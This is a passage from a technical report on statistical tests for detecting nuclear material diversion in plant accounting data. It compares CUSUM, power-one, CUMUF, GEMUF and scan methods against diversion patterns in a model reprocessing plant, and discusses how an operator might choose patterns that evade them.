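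The reset matters most for a late diversion. Suppose the values have a standard deviation of one and nothing has gone missing for 40 weeks. An ordinary running total then has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, and could easily stand at −6. A new loss would have to make up this deficit before it showed. A CUSUM can't fall below zero, so past errors can't build up a deficit that hides a new loss.

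General work on change detection supports the comparison. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) compares Page's test with running totals from the start of monitoring, which statisticians also call CUSUMs, and finds Page's test more robust to the timing and size of the change. Kirch and Stoehr (2019), in *Sequential change point tests based on U-statistics*, report that when the change comes early, Page-type tests do almost as well as tests that use all the data, and that they do better when it comes late.

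For a fixed rate of false alarms, Page's test also minimizes the worst-case expected delay. Baron and Malov credit Lorden and Moustakides with proving this. The test is therefore the natural choice if an early alarm matters more than the chance of detection by a fixed date. But the proof assumes that the inspector knows the distribution of the values before and after the change. For normally distributed values with a standard deviation of one, he has to know the loss per period, δ, and the best reference value is k = δ/2, halfway between the average without a loss and the average with one.

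*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) shows how much can go wrong if the inspector assumes the wrong distribution. It simulates a uranium enrichment plant that occasionally makes 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium between legal orders. The inspector sees only how long each order takes and how much power the plant draws, and both vary a lot because customers order different products. CUSUM tests that treated the two measurements separately did poorly. Multiplying time by power gives the energy used, which a diversion raises by more than six times its normal spread for a given product. Of the four methods tested, only a CUSUM that modelled the two measurements jointly and allowed for the different products detected the diversion with a reasonable delay.

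The inspector chooses h to control false alarms. For a CUSUM no formula as simple as 1/α gives the average run length, but for independent values it satisfies an equation that Avenhaus and colleagues derive. If L(z) is the expected number of further periods when the sum stands at z, then

L(z) = 1 + L(0) F(k − z) + ∫₀ʰ L(y) f(y − z + k) dy,

where f is the probability density of the values and F is their cumulative distribution. The 1 stands for the next period. After it, the sum has either returned to zero, which happens with probability F(k − z), or moved to some level y between zero and h, or crossed h and ended the test. A computer can solve this equation for L(0), the average run length from a fresh start.

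If testing has an end date, the inspector can again use an overall false-alarm probability. Baron and Malov calculate suitable thresholds for a fixed number of periods. They also note that the same threshold applies to a change that comes and goes several times, which is useful against an operator who takes material in bursts.

### Three diversions worked by hand

Suppose the values are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of one, as SITMUF values do. The inspector could test each period separately with a threshold of 1.645, which gives an average of 20 periods between false alarms. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 2.1 has almost the same average, according to the equation above. In each of the following cases, the operator takes a total of 5 standard deviations, and all measurement errors are zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

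| Diversion | CUSUM after each period | Single-period test | CUSUM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in one period | 4.75 | Alarm at once | Alarm at once |
| 0.5 in each of 10 periods | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, … 2.00, 2.25, 2.50 | No alarm | Alarm in period 9 |
| 0.2 in each of 25 periods | 0, 0, 0, … | No alarm | No alarm |

The single large loss exceeds both thresholds. In the ten-period case, no value comes near 1.645, but each one adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to the CUSUM, which passes 2.1 in the ninth period. By then the operator has taken nine-tenths of what he wanted. In the last case, each value is 0.2, which is below the reference value of 0.25, so the sum goes negative every period and the inspector resets it to zero. This could continue for a hundred periods without an alarm. A plain running total with a threshold of 1.645√n for n periods would set off an alarm after 68 periods, but by then the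 operator would have taken 13.6 standard deviations.

Random errors in real data make the differences less stark. If the operator takes 0.5 every period, these errors will sometimes push a single value over 1.645, so the single-period test takes about 8 periods on average to raise an alarm and the CUSUM about 7. Even the loss of 0.2 shortens the CUSUM's average run length from 20 periods to about 12.

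A CUSUM has a much larger advantage when the inspector can tolerate few false alarms. The next table applies the usual limit of 5% per year, or about 780 weeks between false alarms. It gives approximate average delays in weeks, calculated here for uncorrelated values and for losses that continue until the alarm:

| Test | Threshold | Loss of 0.25 a week | Loss of 0.5 a week | Loss of 1 a week | Loss of 3 a week |
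|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-period | 3.0 | 350 | 170 | 46 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0 | 26.8 | 100 | 54 | 27 | 9 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25 | 8.1 | 86 | 29 | 11 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 4.8 | 130 | 36 | 10 | 2.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 1 | 2.5 | 220 | 70 | 14 | 1.7 |

The best CUSUM in the table, with k = 0.25, needs 29 weeks to detect a loss of 0.5 a week, while the single-period test needs 170. But that CUSUM would often miss one isolated loss of 5, which would raise its sum by only 4.75, well short of its threshold of 8.1. The single-period test, with a threshold of 3.0, would detect the same loss about 98% of the time.

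### Losses below the reference value

The table confirms that k = δ/2 gives the shortest delay for each size of loss that has a matching k. It also shows how much a wrong guess lengthens the delay. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) reports that a poor choice of the expected change can substantially reduce the power of Page's test. A poor choice does the most harm when the true loss is smaller than k. The sum then drifts downwards, only a chance run of errors can carry it over the threshold h, and the delay grows exponentially with h. If the loss is larger than k, the sum drifts upwards and the delay grows roughly in proportion to h.

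An operator who knows the reference value can therefore stay below it. Suppose the inspector uses k = 0.5 and the operator takes 0.25 standard deviations a week for a 40-week year, or 10 in all. The CUSUM would raise an alarm during the year roughly 25% of the time. A single test of the year's total, at the same 5% false-alarm probability, would detect the loss 47% of the time.

Setting k to zero does not solve the problem. Avenhaus and colleagues did this for their CUSUM of untransformed MUF values, but when values are uncorrelated, the threshold has to rise to 26.8 to prevent false alarms, and the test is slower than with k = 0.25 for every loss in the table. In 1971, Lorden suggested calculating the statistic for every loss above some minimum size and using the largest result. The inspector then doesn't have to guess the exact loss, but he still has to choose the minimum, and the operator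 can stay below it.

Inspectors can try out these choices in MAPIT, Sandia's free software package for designing accounting systems for plants that handle nuclear material in bulk (Shoman, 2024, *MAPIT User's Guide*). Sandia National Laboratories' documentation page, *Page's trend test*, recommends k = δ/2, with smaller values for protracted losses and larger ones for abrupt losses, and mentions that inspectors may run one test of each kind. As of version 1.4.6, however, the graphical interface fixes k at 0.5, which suits a loss of one standard deviation per period, and only users who write their own code can change it. In the ten-period example above, this setting would subtract exactly what the operator took each period, so the sum would stay at zero.

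The program code printed on the same page also seems to differ from the formula. From the second period on, it adds the current value to the previous period's value, not to the previous CUSUM, and then subtracts k. A statistic calculated this way never covers more than two periods, so it could not accumulate a protracted loss. Anyone who relies on the package to detect slow diversions should check which calculation their version performs.

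### The power-one test

The CUMUF test needs an end date, and an open-ended CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. The power-one test, which Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund developed in the late 1960s, avoids both limitations. The inspector adds up the transformed MUF values, each divided by its standard deviation, and raises an alarm if the total after period i lies further from zero than

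bᵢ = √[(i + g)(ln(i/g + 1) − 2 ln α)].

Here α is the false-alarm probability for the whole infinite series, and g is a positive number the inspector chooses to set how false alarms are distributed over time. Without diversion, the total's typical distance from zero grows roughly in proportion to √i. The threshold rises slightly faster, which keeps the chance of ever crossing it at or below α. A constant loss makes the total grow in proportion to i, so it must eventually cross the threshold. The test therefore detects any constant loss, however small, with probability one, which gives the test its name.

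The test can take a long time to detect a small, steady loss. With α = 5% and g = 1, a loss of 0.5 standard deviations per period crosses the threshold after 40 periods if the errors cancel out. A loss of 0.2, which the CUSUM in the hand-worked example reset to zero every time, takes about 290 periods. By then the operator would have taken 58 standard deviations of material. If he needs less than that, he can stop before the alarm.

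The test also handles abrupt losses badly once it has been running for a while, since it never resets:

| Period | Threshold with g = 1 | Threshold with g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 60 | 24.8 | 23.6 |

With g = 1, a loss of 5 in the first period would probably cause an alarm, but in period 60 the operator could probably take several times as much at once without causing one. A larger g lowers the later thresholds a little but raises the early ones a lot.

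Certain detection also depends on recalibration. If the instruments keep the same systematic error forever, the transformation gradually removes a steady loss from the data, and the total no longer grows in proportion to i. The 12% limit on detecting a steady loss of 1.25 kg a week at the model plant without recalibration therefore applies to this test too.

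## How six tests performed against ten diversion patterns in a model plant

Worked examples show which pattern each test is weak against, but not how much that weakness matters in a plant with realistic measurement errors. Avenhaus and colleagues quantified this for their model reprocessing plant, which has a throughput of 1,000 tonnes of uranium and plutonium a year. Each test runs over 60 weekly balance periods without instrument recalibration and has a total false-alarm probability of 5%.

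Since no agreed criterion weighs detection probability against speed, they could not calculate a single hardest pattern for the comparison. They used nine plausible patterns in three groups, and then added a constant loss in every week:

| Pattern | Weeks with a loss | Loss in each of those weeks, for a total of 50 kg |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 40 in a row, starting in week 1, 11 or 21 | 1.25 kg |
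| B1 | 10–15 and 35–40 | 4.17 kg |
| B2 | 20–25 and 45–50 | 4.17 kg |
| B3 | 30–35 and 55–60 | 4.17 kg |
| C1, C2, C3 | Every fifth week, eight times, starting in week 1, 11 or 21 | 6.25 kg |
| Constant | All 60 | 0.83 kg |

Avenhaus and colleagues call the B patterns abrupt, but all ten patterns are protracted by the IAEA's definition, because at a total of 50 kg no single removal reaches a significant quantity. The study therefore compares slow diversions with somewhat faster ones and includes no case in which the operator takes everything in one week.

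### Losses that start or stop

One of the six tests, the Neyman-Pearson test for the actual pattern, serves only as a benchmark. Two others work with the MUF values as they are: the truncated CUMUF test and a CUSUM with a reference value of zero. The remaining three work with transformed MUF values: a separate test of each week, a CUSUM and the power-one test. For a total loss of 30 kg, these are the probabilities, in percent, of an alarm by week 60:

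| Pattern | Neyman-Pearson | CUMUF | CUSUM, raw MUF | Single-week, transformed MUF | CUSUM, transformed MUF | Power-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 97.3 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 76.4 | 32.4 |
| A2 | 92.1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 10.4 | 54.7 | 45.7 |
| A3 | 97.3 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 88.9 | 70.8 |
| B1 | 99.9 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 58.6 | 91.3 | 52.1 |
| B2 | 99.8 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 74.6 | 96.3 | 71.6 |
| B3 | 99.9 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 97.8 | 70.4 |
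| C1 | 99.9 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 19.4 | 83.1 | 42.4 |
| C2 | 99.9 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| C3 | 99.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 87.5 | 69.9 |

The two tests on raw MUF values have detection probabilities barely above the false-alarm probability. Of the three tests on transformed values, the CUSUM performs best against every pattern. The single-week test is the most sensitive to how concentrated the loss is. It has an 81% probability of detecting 30 kg taken in two late blocks (B3), but only 13% when the same amount is spread over the first 40 weeks (A1). The CUSUM's probabilities are 98% and 76%.

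The raw CUSUM has the same 7.5% detection probability in every row because the systematic error persists from week to week. If that error is positive, the running sum keeps climbing and hardly ever resets, so by week 60 it is practically the 60-week total. This removes the main advantage of a CUSUM, which is that it discards earlier data when it resets. The inspector has to set the threshold at roughly 250 kg to allow for the climb. The test then behaves like the plain test of the total, which would detect 30 kg with a probability of 7.3% whatever the pattern.

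Most of the differences within a group come from the weeks in which the operator takes nothing. The inspector can use these clean weeks to estimate the systematic error. In the B patterns, the single-week test improves from 59% to 75% to 81% as the number of clean weeks before the first loss rises from 9 to 19 to 29. All three A patterns have 20 clean weeks. These are consecutive in A1 and A3, but in A2 half come before the loss and half after it, and the CUSUM is much weaker (55%).

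The operator gains little against the CUSUM by pausing between removals. The test's results for the C patterns are close to those for the A patterns, and Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that taking material every fifth week is only a special form of continuous loss.

The tests rank in much the same order when the total diverted is larger. At 50 kg, the CUSUM on transformed values detects each of the nine patterns with a probability of at least 94%, and the power-one test with at least 79%. The single-week test exceeds 99% for the B patterns but reaches only 25% to 39% for the A patterns. The CUMUF test never exceeds 12%.

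### A loss in every week

The results change completely when the operator takes an equal amount in each of the 60 weeks. This is almost exactly the pattern that is hardest to detect in the game between inspector and violator. The table again gives detection probabilities in percent:

| Test | 50 kg in total | 500 kg in total |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman-Pearson | 9.3 | 94.5 |
| CUMUF | 8.5 | 90.3 |
| CUSUM, raw MUF | 9.3 | 94.4 |
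| Single-week, transformed MUF | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| CUSUM, transformed MUF | 5.3 | 26.4 |
| Power-one | 5.2 | 49.6 |

At 50 kg, the three tests that did best before are no better than raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases. At 500 kg, the order is reversed. The CUMUF test has a detection probability of 90%, while the CUSUM on transformed values, previously the best of the usable tests, has 26%.

This happens because a loss present from the first week looks just like a constant measurement bias, and the transformation subtracts both. The 50 kg loss is equivalent to an input measurement that reads only a third of a percent too high.

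Even for a 500 kg diversion, or 8.3 kg a week, most of the evidence in the transformed values comes from the first few weeks. Based on the plant's variances, the transformed values average 2.1 standard deviations in the first week, 1.8 in the second, 1.2 in the third, and less than 0.2 by the tenth. The single-week test raises an alarm at 3.3 standard deviations, so its chance of doing so is about 11% in the first week and 7% in the second. After that, the chance falls toward the ordinary false-alarm rate.

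The CUMUF test avoids this difficulty because it does not estimate the bias from the data. It uses the inspector's prior belief that the instruments' systematic error has a standard deviation of about 2.6 kg a week. A bias of that size could easily explain a persistent excess of 0.83 kg, but 8.3 kg is too large to be plausible.

This limits the practical value of the CUMUF test's advantage. Five hundred kilograms is more than 60 significant quantities, or 3.3% of all the plutonium that enters the plant in 60 weeks. None of the six tests works against a constant loss of the amounts that matter most to an inspector under these conditions.

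The operator has to be disciplined to benefit from this. Suppose he takes 50 kg at an even rate from the first week but stops before the end, and the inspector uses the Neyman-Pearson test for that pattern. The plant's variances then give these approximate results:

| Weeks between the last removal and week 60 | Best possible detection probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 20 | over 99.9% |

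The figures are the same if the operator starts late and continues to the end. Even a few weeks without diversion give the inspector something to compare the rest with. To avoid this, the operator must divert throughout the period the inspector's record covers.

The violator also depends on nobody recalibrating the instruments. With weekly recalibration, the constant 50 kg loss would remain visible in the transformed values, at about 0.3 standard deviations a week, and tests based on those values could accumulate this signal. The reversal in the table therefore results largely from instruments keeping the same error for a year and a half.

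Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that no test has the highest detection probability against every pattern. They say that sums of raw MUF values work best when losses occur in every period and that transformed values work best when losses occur in only some periods, and they suggest combining one test of each kind. The evidence for raw sums comes from losses of hundreds of kilograms, while the advantage of transformed values already appears at 30 kg.

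### How soon the alarm comes

The detection probabilities above count any alarm up to week 60, however late. Avenhaus and colleagues also calculated the average week of the alarm for a 50 kg loss, but only where the detection probability exceeded 99%. An average says little if many runs end without an alarm. A dash marks the combinations that did not qualify:

| Pattern | First loss | Single-week, transformed MUF | CUSUM, transformed MUF | Power-one |
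|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Week 1 | – | 49.5 | – |
| A3 | Week 21 | – | 31.5 | 34.4 |
| B1 | Week 10 | 14.5 | 14.2 | – |
| B2 | Week 20 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| B3 | Week 30 | 31.6 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| C1 | Week 1 | – | 47.2 | – |
| C3 | Week 21 | – | 29.5 | 32.4 |

The tests perform similarly where they can be compared. In the B patterns, the alarm comes two to five weeks after the first removal. The study's text gives 10 to 14 periods for these patterns, which cannot be right, although that range would fit the delays for A3. The true delays are probably a little longer than those in the table, because the averages presumably include a few false alarms from before the loss began.

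Two weeks is quick compared with an annual balance, but it is about as long as the IAEA's conversion time for plutonium oxide or nitrate. By the time of the average alarm in the B patterns, the operator has taken about 10 to 20 kg, more than one significant quantity.

The CUSUM has a 99.8% chance of detecting A1, but the average alarm comes more than nine weeks after the operator has taken the last of the 50 kg. During the 40 weeks of diversion, the inspector's estimate of the bias rises to include the loss of 1.25 kg a week. When the removals stop, the MUF values drop but the estimate still includes that loss, so the transformed values turn negative and reach about 1.5 standard deviations below zero within eight weeks. The CUSUM eventually raises an alarm because it is two-sided and also responds to negative values.

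A detection probability of 99.8% therefore has a different meaning here than the similar figures for the B patterns, because the inspector learns of the 50 kg loss some time after it happened. He must also interpret the alarm correctly, since a fall in the MUF values could equally mean that someone has repaired a faulty scale.

### Comparisons with other tests and plants

A second Karlsruhe study, Seifert's *Der GEMUF-Test und Fragen zur Near-Real-Time-Accountancy* (1987), used the same plant but closed the balance every 15 working days, giving 20 periods. It compared nine tests, five of them versions of Seifert's own GEMUF test, which estimates the unknown diversion pattern from the data. In Seifert's preferred version, the estimated loss in a period is a weighted average of five neighbouring MUF values, with triple weight on the middle one. The inspector puts these estimates into the Neyman-Pearson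 formula in place of the true amounts.

A GEMUF test does best against isolated losses when it uses each MUF value alone as the estimate, because averaging would spread a single removal over neighbouring values. Longer averages reduce the random error and do better against a steady loss.

Seifert also included a "corrected" Page's test from an Australian study, which uses the covariance matrix to look for the start of a loss. This table shows four of his patterns, with detection probabilities in percent. The first three have a total loss of 40 kg and the last 300 kg:

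| Test | Periods 1–13 | Periods 3–6 and 12–15 | Periods 4, 8, 12 and 16 | All 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUMUF | 16 | 12 | 10 | 96 |
| Power-one | 53 | 26 | 29 | 62 |
| CUSUM, transformed MUF | 90 | 44 | 26 | 44 |
| Corrected Page's test | 7 | 71 | 58 | 73 |
| GEMUF, preferred version | 88 | 96 | 71 | 83 |

The reversal appears again with the CUMUF test, which is the best against a loss in all 20 periods and close to useless against the first three patterns. Seifert also found that an alarm for the constant loss comes at the beginning or not at all, which is consistent with how quickly the transformed values fade. The corrected Page's test performs worst against a loss that is already under way in the first period and later stops, because the test responds only to the start of a loss.

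The CUSUM on transformed values does much worse against two blocks of losses here than in the 1985 study. This is not surprising, because the operator starts diverting after only two clean periods and the inspector has a third as many balances.

Seifert added four patterns in which the operator alternately takes material and puts some back. In two of them he begins after six clean periods, and in the other two at once. For a net loss of 40 kg, the CUSUM on transformed values detects the two delayed patterns with probabilities of 81% and 93%, but the immediate ones with only 8% and 21%. The preferred GEMUF test detects the immediate ones with probabilities of 53% and 80%. The delayed and immediate patterns differ in more than their starting dates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, but it supports Seifert's view that several of the tests need a loss-free start.

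Averaged over the ten patterns without returns, the preferred GEMUF test has a detection probability of 81%, compared with 66% for the CUSUM test on transformed values. This average depends on which patterns are included, and nine of the ten contain periods with no diversion. A violator who knew the tests would choose the tenth, a constant loss of 100 kg, which the GEMUF test detects with a probability of 14% and the CUMUF test with a probability of 30%. Seifert doubted that any single test would be enough.

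The kilogram figures in the two Karlsruhe studies are not directly comparable. A persistent systematic error should triple when the balance period triples, but Seifert's figure for the transfers, 4.45 kg, is only √3 times the five-day value, as if the error were random. This makes the standard deviation of his total balance about 89 kg instead of 154 kg. Relative to these standard deviations, his 300 kg loss and the 500 kg loss of 1985 are about equally large, since 300 kg is 3.4 times 89 kg and 500 kg is 3.2 times 154 kg.

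His results also contain sampling error, because he estimated each probability from 1,000 or 1,200 simulated series. A figure near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Chance could easily explain the gap between 90% and 88% in the first column of the table, but not the gap between 96% and 44% in the last.

Another study of the period, *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, compares the common tests by their average detection times for a protracted loss, using idealized data from an industrial-scale reprocessing plant. It starts from the same conflict between sensitivity and speed. It discusses how an inspectorate might choose a test rather than recommending one, which is reasonable if the choice depends on how the inspectorate values an early alarm.

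### Errors of unknown size

All these figures assume that the inspector knows the covariance matrix of the MUF values exactly. Avenhaus (1987), in *On the Effect of Systematic Errors in Near Real Time Accountancy*, found that when the inspector does not know the variance of the systematic error, the average run length of tests on transformed values can tend towards infinity. The inspector might then wait forever for an alarm. The CUMUF test is only partly exempt, because setting its thresholds requires the matrix, although calculating its running total does not.

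Later research at Los Alamos National Laboratory treats the matrix as something to estimate. In *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, Burr and Hamada call it the key quantity that determines the probability of detecting a loss. Training data can improve the estimate, but if the operator was already diverting material at a constant rate when the inspector collected them, the inspector could mistake part of the loss for normal plant behaviour.

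Other work from the same laboratory changes when the inspector decides. All the tests in the Karlsruhe comparisons wait for a balance period to end. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compares this period-driven approach with data-driven testing, in which the inspector decides as the data arrive whether to raise an alarm or continue. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) studies hybrid tests that can also use readings from the production process. Faster data could shorten the delays found for the B patterns but would not distinguish a constant loss from bias.

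Variation in the plant's throughput might help an inspector distinguish diversion from measurement bias. The model plant runs at a steady rate with the same inventory every week, which is the most favourable case for an operator who wants his diversion to look like bias. In a real plant, throughput rises and falls. The error from a measurement that reads half a percent too high changes with throughput, while a removal of 1.25 kg a week does not, so an inspector could look for the part of MUF that stays constant when production slows. An operator who anticipated this could take a fixed percentage of the input instead of a fixed weight, but he would then have to take less whenever the plant slowed down, and would need longer to collect the same 50 kg.

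## Running two tests together without too many false alarms

Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running two tests together, one on sums of raw MUF values and one on transformed values, with an alarm if either test raises one. They expect the pair to cover most of the patterns they considered, but they give no detection probabilities for it. Several people had proposed using all the available procedures at once, but the study rejects this because the false-alarm probability would "get out of control".

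### Dividing the 5%

Bonferroni's inequality keeps the pair of tests within its false-alarm limit. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so if each test has a false-alarm probability of 2.5%, the pair's is at most 5%, however the results are correlated. If the tests are independent, it is 4.94%.

Each test has to use a higher threshold than it would alone, and how much this weakens detection depends on the test. At the plant with weekly recalibration and a 60-week record, halving the plain total's false-alarm allowance raises its threshold from 1.645 to 1.96 standard deviations and lowers its chance of detecting a 50 kg loss from 78% to 67%. A test of single weeks is affected less, because its threshold is already so high that a slight increase halves the false alarms. The threshold rises from 12.6 kg to 13.4 kg, and the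 one-week loss it can detect with 95% probability rises from about 19 kg to about 20 kg.

The two tests don't have to split the false-alarm rate equally. With 4% for the total and 1% for the single weeks, the total has a 74% chance of detecting a 50 kg loss, and the detectable one-week loss is still only 21 kg. An inspector worried about slow losses can recover most of the lost power this way.

The two-week example is small enough to work out the recommended pair exactly. This table adds it to the earlier figures for a loss of 19.89 kg. The last two columns are calculated here from the plant's variances:

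| When the 19.89 kg goes | CUMUF alone | Transformed MUF alone | Pair, 2.5% each | Pair, thresholds set for a true 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each week | 93.6% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| All in week 2 | 92.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| All in week 1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

If each test has a false-alarm probability of 2.5%, the pair's is only about 3.4%. Both tests check the same MUF in the first week, and their second-week checks overlap, so many false alarms coincide. Bonferroni's inequality counts these twice. If the inspector lowers both thresholds until the pair's false-alarm probability reaches 5%, its worst-case detection probability is about 92%, almost the same as for the CUMUF test alone, and it no longer has that test's weakness against a late loss. Over 60 weeks he would have to find such thresholds by simulation, but the better detection is worth the effort.

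Six independent tests at 5% each would raise a false alarm in 26% of cases, so to keep the total at 5%, the inspector has to give each test a smaller share. Suppose a loss is just large enough for one test at 5% to detect it with 95% probability. If the 5% is split equally between two tests, that same test detects the loss with 91% probability, and if it is split among six, 81%. An extra test is therefore worth adding only if it covers patterns the others miss. At the model plant without recalibration, a CUSUM of raw MUF values behaves almost exactly like the plain total, so running both would use up part of the 5% and add almost no detection.

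### Scanning every run of weeks

Another approach is to examine every unbroken run of balance periods instead of choosing a few tests. N periods contain N(N + 1)/2 such runs, or 820 in a 40-week year. Argentesi and colleagues describe how Los Alamos National Laboratory did this. For each run, a program adds up the MUF values and applies a sequential probability ratio test, which compares the likelihood of the data with and without a loss. It repeats the test at several false-alarm levels to find the strictest threshold the run passes.

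The results go on an alarm-sequence chart, with the first period of a run on one axis and the last on the other. A letter from A to G marks each run that sets off an alarm. G stands for results that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. A single large loss and a series of small ones produce different shapes on the chart, so a practised reader could tell roughly when the loss began and ended.

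That left the final judgment to the reader, and nobody knew the false-alarm probability of a whole chart. The pattern-recognition method of Argentesi and colleagues replaces the reader's judgment with a score. Each run gets points according to how many thresholds it passed. For each run, the program then adds up the points of all runs that share its first or last period, and it picks the run with the highest total. If that total exceeds a threshold, the program reports a loss in that run's periods and estimates the amount from the sum of their MUF values. This estimate tends to be too high because the program picks out runs in which measurement error has added to the apparent loss.

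To set the threshold, they simulated series of 25 balances with no loss and chose the score that only 5% of the series exceeded. Bonferroni's inequality would have been far too cautious, because overlapping runs share most of their data. In a rough calculation for 40 uncorrelated values, dividing the 5% among 820 runs requires a threshold of 3.8 standard deviations for each run, while about 3.4 is enough to hold the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

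In the simulations, the method detected a one-period loss of three standard deviations about 53% of the time. An inspector who knew the period in advance would have detected it 91% of the time, but in practice he wouldn't know it. Separate tests of all 25 periods would detect it about 55% of the time if the values were independent, so the method is only slightly worse at detecting abrupt losses, even though it also tests for slow ones. Argentesi and colleagues also compared it with sums over fixed runs of 1, 6 and 25 balances. A fixed run did better when it covered exactly the periods of the loss. They argue that the fair comparison is with the sum of all 25, because the inspector doesn't know when the loss occurred, and their method did better than that sum. This comparison somewhat favors their method, because persistent systematic errors made up nearly all the variance of the 25-balance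 total, and the simulated losses were short enough for the method to avoid most of that error.

### What each method assumes about length

Research on changes that begin and end at unknown times has produced simpler tests related to the scan. A finite moving average adds up the most recent w values and raises an alarm if the sum is too high, which suits a diversion that lasts about w periods. A window-limited CUSUM checks all sums that end in the current period and reach back no more than w periods, so it needs only an upper limit on the diversion's length, while the ordinary CUSUM has no such limit. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, derive all three from maximum likelihood, assuming different degrees of knowledge about how long the change lasts.

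Even methods that accept any length favour some lengths over others. The next table shows the total loss, in standard deviations of one week's value, that would set off each alarm if the measurement errors happened to cancel. The operator takes equal amounts over one, ten or forty weeks. Each test stands alone with a false-alarm probability of about 5% per 40-week year, and the values are uncorrelated:

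| Test | One week | Ten weeks | Forty weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weeks | 3.0 | 30 | 120 |
| CUSUM, k = 1 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 18.1 |
| Ten-week moving sum | 8.4 | 8.4 | 34 |
| Scan of every run | 3.4 | 10.7 | 21 |
| Total for the year | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The scan is close to the best test for a diversion lasting one week and does tolerably for ten, but for one spread over forty weeks it needs twice as much missing material as a test on the year's total. The year contains forty single weeks and only one forty-week run, so short runs cause most of the scan's false alarms and raise the threshold for long ones. An inspector could correct this by setting a lower threshold for long runs and a higher one for short runs, but he would again have to decide how long he expects a diversion to last.

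Sokolov and colleagues also question how to measure success. In some applications, such as detecting water contamination, a late alarm is still useful. In others, such as detecting an incoming attack, an alarm after a fixed time counts as a miss, so the aim should be to maximize the probability of detection within that time. Plutonium diversion falls between the two, since other governments would want to know of the loss even after the conversion time had passed.

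They propose limiting the chance of a false alarm in any stretch of m periods, given that none has occurred before. If this chance is at most α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1 + m(1/α − 1) periods. A limit of 5% in any 40 weeks therefore gives an average of at least 761 weeks, close to the 780 used for the earlier CUSUM comparison. A long average doesn't guarantee a low chance in every stretch, because a test can still bunch its false alarms in certain periods. This matters to an authority that has to report every year.

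### The operator's reply

Now suppose the operator knows which pair the inspector uses. For simplicity, let one test check each week separately and the other the total for a 40-week year, each with a 2.5% false-alarm probability. The operator needs ten standard deviations of material and takes it evenly over an unbroken run of weeks. The table gives approximate detection probabilities by the end of the year, calculated for uncorrelated values. Its last column shows what an inspector could achieve who knew the exact pattern:

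| Weeks of diversion | Single-week test | Total for the year | Either test | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 35% | 92% | over 99% |
| 5 | 46% | 35% | 61% | over 99% |
| 10 | 14% | 35% | 42% | 94% |
| 20 | 7% | 35% | 39% | 72% |
| 40 | 6% | 35% | 38% | 47% |

If the operator cares only about escaping detection, he takes all forty weeks. But taking ten weeks raises his risk only from 38% to 42%, and he has the material thirty weeks sooner. An operator would choose something like ten weeks if he were in any hurry, or if he feared that each extra week gave an informant or an unannounced visit another chance to expose him. At that pace, the pair of tests also falls furthest short of the best possible test, by about 50 percentage points. One quantity spread over ten weeks is too small each week for the single-week test to detect, and the total for the year includes the errors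 of thirty irrelevant weeks, which obscure the loss.

The obvious fix is to add a third test, a ten-week moving sum, and split the 5% three ways. By itself, the moving sum would catch the ten-week diversion a little more than half the time. The total's own chance of detection would drop from 35% to 29%, though the moving sum would make up part of this loss. The operator's best compromise would then shift towards a longer diversion.

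In a real plant with correlated errors, the inspector has to look for such gaps by simulation. He would generate perhaps 10,000 series of measurement errors from the covariance matrix, with no loss, and adjust the thresholds until 5% of the series cause an alarm. He would then add a diversion pattern to the same series, count the alarms, and repeat this for every start and duration. Over 40 weeks there are only 820 unbroken patterns, so a computer can test them all quickly. Patterns with pauses or uneven amounts are far more numerous, so he would start from the unbroken patterns that cause the fewest alarms and vary them.

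With 10,000 series, an estimated detection probability near 50% is uncertain by about one percentage point. The lowest of many estimates will probably be a little too low by chance, so he should check the worst pattern again with new series. If he changes the thresholds in response, he has to repeat the search, because the operator can change plans too.

Simulation can only find gaps that the error model contains. At the model plant without recalibration, the plain total, with its 2.5% share of the false-alarm budget, has a 5% chance of detecting a loss of 50 kg spread over all 60 weeks. No division of that budget would make such a loss much easier to detect.

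### After an alarm

Most alarms will be false if diversion is rare. Suppose one plant in a hundred is diverting material in a given year, and the tests detect 80% of such cases with a false-alarm probability of 5%. Among 1,000 plants, inspectors would see 8 genuine alarms and about 50 false ones. If they followed each alarm with a second, independent check that had the same error rates, and dismissed those that failed it, about 6 genuine alarms and 2 or 3 false ones would remain. Each remaining alarm would be much stronger evidence of diversion, but the chance of detecting a diversion would have fallen from 80% to 64%. Inspectors should account for this loss when they design the tests.

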